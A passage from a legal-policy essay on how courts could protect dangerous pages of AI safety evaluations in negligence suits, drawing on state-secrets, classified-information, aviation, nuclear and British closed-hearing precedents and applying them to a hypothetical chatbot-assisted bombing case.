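A convincing study would compare a developer's records before and after an event that increased fear of lawsuits, such as the Slack ruling or the Tumbler Ridge suits. It would count how many safety tests the developer ran each month, how many led to a written report and how often a lawyer received a copy. If the number of tests held steady while the reports became shorter and more of them went to lawyers, fear of discovery would be a likely cause. Figures from a developer that nobody had sued would help rule out other explanations, such as new laws or a change in how the staff work. An evaluator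 like METR could collect the counts without publishing the reports' contents.

Published safety reports would be a poorer source, since their length also depends on marketing and legal requirements. Interviews would be cheap, and Schwarcz and colleagues have shown that people in a similar business will talk to researchers. A researcher could ask AI testers whether anyone had told them not to write something down, though the testers might reasonably worry that someone would subpoena the interview notes. Sworn testimony occasionally helps too, as when former insiders described OpenAI's safety reviews in *Musk v. OpenAI*.

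The strongest single sign would be an outside evaluator finding a serious fault that the developer's staff already knew about but had never recorded. Someone would still need to ask the staff why they hadn't recorded it, because in the hospitals, most of the harm that went unreported did so for reasons that had little to do with lawyers.

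## How courts handle defense and security secrets, applied to an AI case

AI developers would have less reason to fear recording bad test results if courts could decide cases without showing the dangerous pages to the other side. But a lawyer can't argue about a document without reading it, and a judge who hears about it only from its owner may decide wrongly. Courts have long dealt with this problem in cases about weapons, spies, airports and nuclear plants. Their solutions differ mainly in who may see the secret and, if nobody may, which side loses the disputed point.

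### A crash in Georgia

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government for negligence. The widows asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force refused. The trial judge told it to let him read the papers so that he could decide whether the law protected them, and it refused that too. He then treated negligence as proved, which a judge can still do under Rule 37 when a party disobeys an order, and awarded the widows $225,000. The justices reversed the award in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). They upheld the government's claim to what lawyers now call the state-secrets privilege and explained how it works:

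- Only the government can claim the privilege or give it up.
- The head of the department that controls the information must claim it formally, after considering the matter personally.
- The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, but has to do so without forcing the secret out.
- The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome it.

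The justices thought the widows had little need for the report, because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew about anything that was not classified. They also said that a judge who is already convinced of the security risk should not insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers. The widows therefore never got the report, no judge read it, and they settled for $170,000.

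In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, discovered on the internet that the government had declassified its papers on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the papers mentioned the secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts, but the Third Circuit ruled against them in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The judges decided that the Air Force's claim could honestly be read as covering the workings of the B-29 itself, which the report did describe. The report also named the squadron and said that the project needed a plane that could fly at 20,000 feet or more. The judges doubted that anyone could tell fifty years later which of these details would have interested a Soviet spy.

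That is a fair answer to an accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show that the widows had to go without the report. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its Supreme Court brief, *Herring v. United States*, that the papers gave no details about the equipment being tested. A judge who had read them in 1950 could probably have blacked out the squadron, the altitude and the engine repairs and released the rest. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, who later wrote a book about the case, thought the Court could have ordered a judge to read the papers privately or simply ruled for the widows, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2009 members of Congress introduced bills that would have made judges review the actual material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege and Other Limits on Litigation Involving Classified Information*,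 but Congress did not pass them.

The Air Force had a second reason for secrecy. Its top lawyer told the court that witnesses would be less frank in future investigations if their statements came out in lawsuits. Hospitals and airlines have made the same argument to protect their own safety reviews. In the widows' case, the lawyer made it in the same affidavit as the claim about military secrets. An AI company could easily mix the two reasons as well, and a judge has to read the documents to tell which reason applies to which sentence.

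### When nobody gets a ruling

State secrets can also end a lawsuit. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack plane, for $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule, and the Navy canceled the contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies argued that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft, which might excuse their failure under the case law. To prove this, they needed to learn what the Air Force had discovered from two secret planes, the B-2 and the F-117A.

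The government cleared ten members of the companies' litigation team to see secret material on those planes, and four of the ten could see even the most sensitive parts. At a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official questioned by both sides revealed secrets that neither team was cleared to hear, and nobody stopped him. Lawyers circulated the unclassified transcript widely and quoted it in unsealed court papers, and government security staff took a month to notice. More secrets came out at another deposition that July. The Air Force then warned that even harmless-sounding questions were too risky, and the trial court ended discovery on the subject.

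Nobody in this episode had bad intentions, and the lawyers had been vetted much more strictly than any expert in an AI case. The weak point was a person talking, and an AI company should worry about the same thing when opposing lawyers question its safety researchers. They know many things that aren't in the documents and may not remember which are sensitive.

Twenty years after the cancellation, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) left both sides where they had stood on the day the companies sued. The government could not recover the $1.35 billion, and the companies could not get back a $1.2 billion award they had won in a lower court. The justices reasoned that if secrecy prevented the companies from making their defense, it would be unjust to let the government pursue its claim. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’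 in Ruling on State Secrets* reports that Justice Antonin Scalia admitted this produced "rough, very rough, equity". He also noted that claiming the state secrets privilege can itself reveal information. The government kept claiming it after clearing people for the B-2 and the F-117A, which suggested that there were other stealth programs.

Private plaintiffs usually fare worse than General Dynamics did, because they are seeking money and get nothing if the court leaves the parties where they stood. *The State Secrets Privilege* (2022), by Elsea and Liu of the Congressional Research Service, describes three situations in which courts dismiss a suit. The plaintiff may be unable to make a basic case without the secret, the defendant may need it for a valid defense, or it may be so central that any trial would risk exposing it. In other cases, the judge excludes the secret evidence and the trial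 goes on without it. The government defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software by invoking the privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

An AI company can't claim the state secrets privilege itself. The government has to make the claim, joining the case if it is not already a party, though Elsea and Liu note that defense contractors seem to have tried to invoke the privilege themselves. Most dangerous-capability evaluations would probably not qualify anyway, since a company's own staff write them, largely from public sources.

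Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon are the most likely exception. The Atomic Energy Act defines secret nuclear information, called restricted data, by its subject, and the government regards such information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. These tests might therefore contain classified text that no official wrote. No court appears to have ruled on whether the definition covers a chatbot's answers.

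A developer that works closely with the military might welcome a state secrets claim by the government, because a successful claim could end the lawsuit as well as keep the evidence out. The requirement that a department head personally consider the claim offers only a little protection against its being used to shield the developer. It makes a senior official responsible for the claim, but that official may also want the developer's products.

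### Substitutes for secret evidence

The government has a harder time keeping secrets when it prosecutes people, because it may have to drop the charges if it withholds secret evidence that a defendant needs. Some defendants exploited this by threatening to reveal secrets at trial, a tactic officials called graymail. Congress responded with the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), which is meant to settle before trial which secrets the defense needs and what could replace them.

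During discovery, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them black out classified items, give the defense a summary, or admit the facts that the items would tend to prove. They can make this request in a written statement that only the judge sees. The defendant must then notify the court in writing of any classified information the defense expects to reveal. Prosecutors can ask for a hearing on whether the defense may use it, and the hearing is closed if the attorney general certifies that an open one might expose the secret. The judge must give written reasons for the ruling on each item. If the judge allows an item, prosecutors can again offer a summary or an admission in its place, and the judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

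If the summary isn't good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the defendant may not reveal the secret, and the judge dismisses the charges. If dismissal would not serve justice, the judge takes a lesser step, such as dismissing some of the charges, deciding the disputed point against the government, or excluding a witness's testimony. Prosecutors can appeal at once, and if they lose, they can still allow the secret to be disclosed.

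This last step probably makes the rest of the act work. Prosecutors have good reason to write an honest summary because a misleading one could lose them the case. In *Reynolds*, by contrast, the government withheld its report with almost no penalty, while the widows gave up a quarter of their award.

The Classified Information Procedures Act applies only to criminal cases and to classified information, so nobody can use it in a civil suit against an AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) lists several rights that the act can affect, including the right to a public trial and the right to confront witnesses. The Constitution gives people in civil suits fewer guarantees, so a civil judge has, if anything, more freedom to accept summaries and admissions in place of sensitive documents. Rule 26(c) already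 lets the judge set the terms on which a company hands over sensitive material, and Rule 37 lets the judge penalize a company that disobeys a discovery order. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court spared the government that penalty because the government can be sued only on terms to which it has consented, a reason that does not apply to an AI company.

### Checking the lawyers

Airlines and nuclear plants keep documents that would help an attacker but that a competitor might not pay for. Congress has created a special category of protected information for each industry, although neither category is classified. These rules are the closest American law comes to protecting secrets because they bear on safety.

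The aviation category, sensitive security information, covers things like screening procedures and assessments of an airport's weak points. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides what belongs in it. This became a serious obstacle after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when victims' families sued the airlines and security companies and much of the evidence about airport screening fell into the category. In a 2006 spending law, Congress gave people in federal civil suits a way to see it:

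- The party must show a substantial need for the information, and that it can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.
- The party or its lawyer goes through a criminal history check and a terrorism check like the ones for airport workers.
- The judge issues an order that sets the terms of access.
- The TSA can still block access by showing that it would put the nation at risk, either because of what the checks found or because the information is too sensitive.

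The government can appeal immediately if the judge grants access, and anyone who misuses the information faces a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation. Another provision bars the agency from using the label to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

The nuclear category, safeguards information, includes the security plans of power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can restrict a document if its release could be expected to harm public health and safety or national security, and the law requires the commission to use the minimum restrictions needed. Readers must need the information for a particular task and pass a background check that includes fingerprinting. They must lock the papers in a security container and may use only computers that meet the commission's rules to work on them. In the commission's licensing hearings, one of its judges can settle disputes about who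 needs to see what.

The commission doesn't always grant outsiders a closed hearing. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked for one on the risk of a terrorist attack on nuclear waste at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The commission refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld its decision.

Either set of rules would suit the riskiest pages of an AI evaluation better than a trade-secret label. Both cover a private company's papers and protect information based on what an attacker could do with it. They also put an agency in charge of the category, so the company doesn't make the final decision about what is secret. Federal law has no such category or agency for AI evaluations. A judge could still adopt the substantial-need test and require a background check in a protective order. A criminal records check would be easy to arrange, but a private litigant can't run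 a terrorism check without the government's help.

Vetting burdens the side that needs the evidence. It takes time, and the family's preferred lawyer or expert may fail the check or refuse to take it. Those who pass may have to keep what they read from their own client, but they can still argue about the actual document, which they could not do with only a summary.

### Closed hearings in Britain

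British courts sometimes let a judge rely on evidence that one side never sees. The system began with immigration cases. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man Britain wanted to deport on national security grounds had not had a proper chance to challenge the decision. The next year Parliament set up a special tribunal for such appeals, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the interests of the person excluded from the hearing.

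The practice spread, and the government wanted to use it when former Guantánamo Bay detainees sued Britain's security services for damages, accusing them of complicity in their mistreatment. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold such closed hearings in an ordinary damages suit unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

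Under the act, a minister or either side can ask the High Court to permit closed material, and the judge can also raise the matter. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose something damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". The attorney general then appoints a special advocate for the excluded party, who reads the secret documents, cross-examines witnesses in the closed hearing and argues for making more of the material open. The judge must consider ordering a summary for the excluded party. If the owner of the material won't provide one, the judge can stop it from relying on that evidence or make it concede a point.

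A special advocate can't freely talk to the excluded party after seeing the closed material, because a question might reveal the secret. Many special advocates have told the government that the system is inherently unfair for this reason. Suppose a secret report says a man met a terrorist in a café. He might be able to prove that he was in the hospital that day, but nobody may ask him about it. The judge may also write a closed judgment, so the man never learns exactly why he lost.

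Closed hearings would be less unfair to the victims of an AI-assisted attack, because the secret papers would be about what the company did, and the victims have no private knowledge of the company's tests that they could use to contradict them. A special advocate would mostly need to consult an expert on weapons or AI. However, an American judge couldn't simply adopt the British system, because the Constitution guarantees a jury in most negligence suits for damages, and somebody would have to vet the jurors or keep the secret from them.

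### An invented case

In the imaginary suit over a chatbot's weapons advice, a man plans a bombing with the chatbot's help and kills a commuter. The commuter's family sues the company for negligence and asks for its dangerous-capability evaluation.

The file shows that on March 3, 17 days before launch, the company asked the model 200 questions about homemade weapons and got usable help on 46. Retraining cut the number to 18. A vice president approved the launch and added that the date would not move. The file includes every question and answer. It also describes three ways around the model's safeguards. The bomber used one, the company has since fixed another, and the third still works on the company's newest model and on competitors' models.

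A sensible judge would treat the parts of the file differently.

| Part of the file | Who sees it before trial | What the jury and the public get |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Both sides, with no restriction | The totals, 46 and 18 out of 200 |
| Date | Both sides, with no restriction | The date |
| Who approved the release | Both sides; only the lawyers and experts see the testers' names | The executive's name and the comment about the launch date |
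| Test questions and answers | A neutral expert, and the family's own vetted expert if the judge finds a substantial need | An agreed statement of how closely the test matched the attack |
| Safeguard weaknesses that the bomber used or the company has fixed | The family's outside lawyers and approved experts, under an attorneys' eyes only label | A general description |
| Safeguard weakness that still works | The judge and the neutral expert | An agreed statement that it exists and, if the expert confirms it, that the bomber did not use it |

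The company would have to produce the first three parts straight away. Those parts might make some of the later requests unnecessary, which fits the Texas magistrate judge's rule that a party must first look for the information in less sensitive places.

### The score, the date and the approval

The company's best argument for hiding the score is that criminals could use it to choose a chatbot. This argument is weak for a year-old model that the company has replaced, but stronger for a model still on sale with the same fault. In that case the judge could delay publication for perhaps 90 days, roughly the time that security researchers often give a software company to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The company would have to fix the fault or explain to the judge why it can't.

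A breakdown of the score by type of weapon is more sensitive than the total because it shows an attacker where to start. The judge could publish the totals and limit the breakdown to the lawyers and experts until the neutral expert has reviewed it.

The date would not help anyone build a weapon, and it proves that the company had its results before launch. The executive's decision is just as harmless to the public, and it is central to the family's case. The testers know how to get weapons instructions out of the model, so criminals or foreign spies might approach them if their names became public. The family's lawyers would get the names and could question the testers under oath. The company could also black out any real legal advice in the approval emails, message by message, as Magistrate Judge Wang made OpenAI do with its Slack discussions.

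### The questions and answers

The family can win without reading the 46 usable answers, which are the most dangerous part of the file. It needs to know whether the company had tested for the kind of bomb that killed the commuter, and whether the model's answers in the test resembled the ones it gave the bomber. A neutral expert could find out by comparing the file with the bomber's chat logs on an offline computer at the company's office. The judge can appoint such an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and decide how the two sides split the fee. The company should pay most of it, since it wants the secrecy.

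Both sides could send the expert written questions before the inspection. The expert might then report that 31 of the questions concerned this type of bomb, that the model gave usable help on 12 of them, and that those answers included the step the bomber could not work out alone. If the company accepted these findings, the lawyers would turn them into a stipulation, a statement of agreed facts that the judge reads to the jury.

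The family could reasonably object that "usable" is a matter of opinion. If that dispute affected the outcome, the judge could borrow the aviation rule and let the family's own expert into the same room after a background check.

Finding a neutral expert may be the hardest practical problem. Many of the people who understand these tests work for AI developers or outside evaluators that rely on the developers' cooperation. An explosives chemist from a university or government laboratory could assess the answers without knowing much about AI, but assessing the weaknesses in the safeguards requires AI expertise, so the judge may need two experts.

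### The weaknesses

The family has to show that the company knew about the trick the bomber used and could have blocked it. The family's lawyers and experts can't do that from a summary, because the argument depends on how simple the trick was and how much a fix would have cost. They should see the full description, but in the kind of secure room companies use for source code. The same goes for the weakness the company has fixed, which might show how quickly the company could act when it wanted to.

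The third weakness is different because a leak could hurt users of several companies' models and people who live near them. The judge should keep it from the family while it can still be exploited, if the neutral expert confirms that it played no part in the attack. If it did play a part, the family's lawyers should see it too, and the company should fix it quickly. The judge should also revisit the question every few months, since the company would have little reason to report that a weakness no longer needs protecting.

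### Keeping the company honest

Several checks could make it hard for the company to pass off embarrassing passages as dangerous ones. The judge could require a senior safety officer to read every withheld passage and swear to what an attacker could do with it, much as a department head must consider a state-secrets claim. The neutral expert would then read all the withheld passages, which is practical for a single evaluation, and tell the judge which ones were dangerous. The judge would rule on each passage in writing.

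The judge could also copy the penalty used in criminal cases. If the company rejected a fair summary and still refused to produce the answers, the judge would tell the jury to accept that the company knew its model could explain this bomb. If the company falsely or carelessly claimed that a passage was dangerous, the judge could make it pay the family's legal costs and remove the protection for that passage. The expert's full report should go to the court on paper, so that a hacker who broke into the electronic filing system would not find it.

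These checks would not stop a witness from saying too much, as the Navy official did in the A-12 case. The lawyers should agree before each deposition which subjects need a closed session, and hold back the transcript until the neutral expert and someone from the company have reviewed it.

### What each side gives up

The family would lose some of its most powerful evidence. Jurors who read the chatbot's bomb instructions would probably be angrier than jurors who heard a judge read an agreed paragraph. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a criminal case, the Supreme Court recognized that a party can usually prove its case with evidence of its own choice and need not accept a bare admission, partly because jurors expect a full story. The family would also have to rely on an expert it did not choose, and the inspections might add months to the case. It could still show the jury the bomber's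 conversations, with the instructions blacked out, and the executive's comment about the launch date.

The company would lose control over its most embarrassing facts, the score and the approval. Other victims could quote them in their own suits, and regulators and reporters could quote them too. The company also could not use the withheld pages in its defense, for example to show that it had found and fixed dozens of other dangerous answers, unless it let the family's expert check those pages.

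The public would have to trust the neutral expert's account of the withheld pages. That seems acceptable for the answers about bombs, because outsiders could compare the score with other companies' results.

A case about a pathogen could be much harder. The two sides might disagree about whether the model gave the attacker a crucial step or only repeated textbook material, and the jury would have to understand the step to decide. A summary vague enough to be safe might leave out details needed for a fair decision. If the judge couldn't find a workable substitute, the fairest course would be to let the company choose between showing the passage to a few vetted experts and having the judge treat the disputed fact as proved. The family would still have to prove the rest of its case, and the company could still contest how much its chatbot contributed to the attack.
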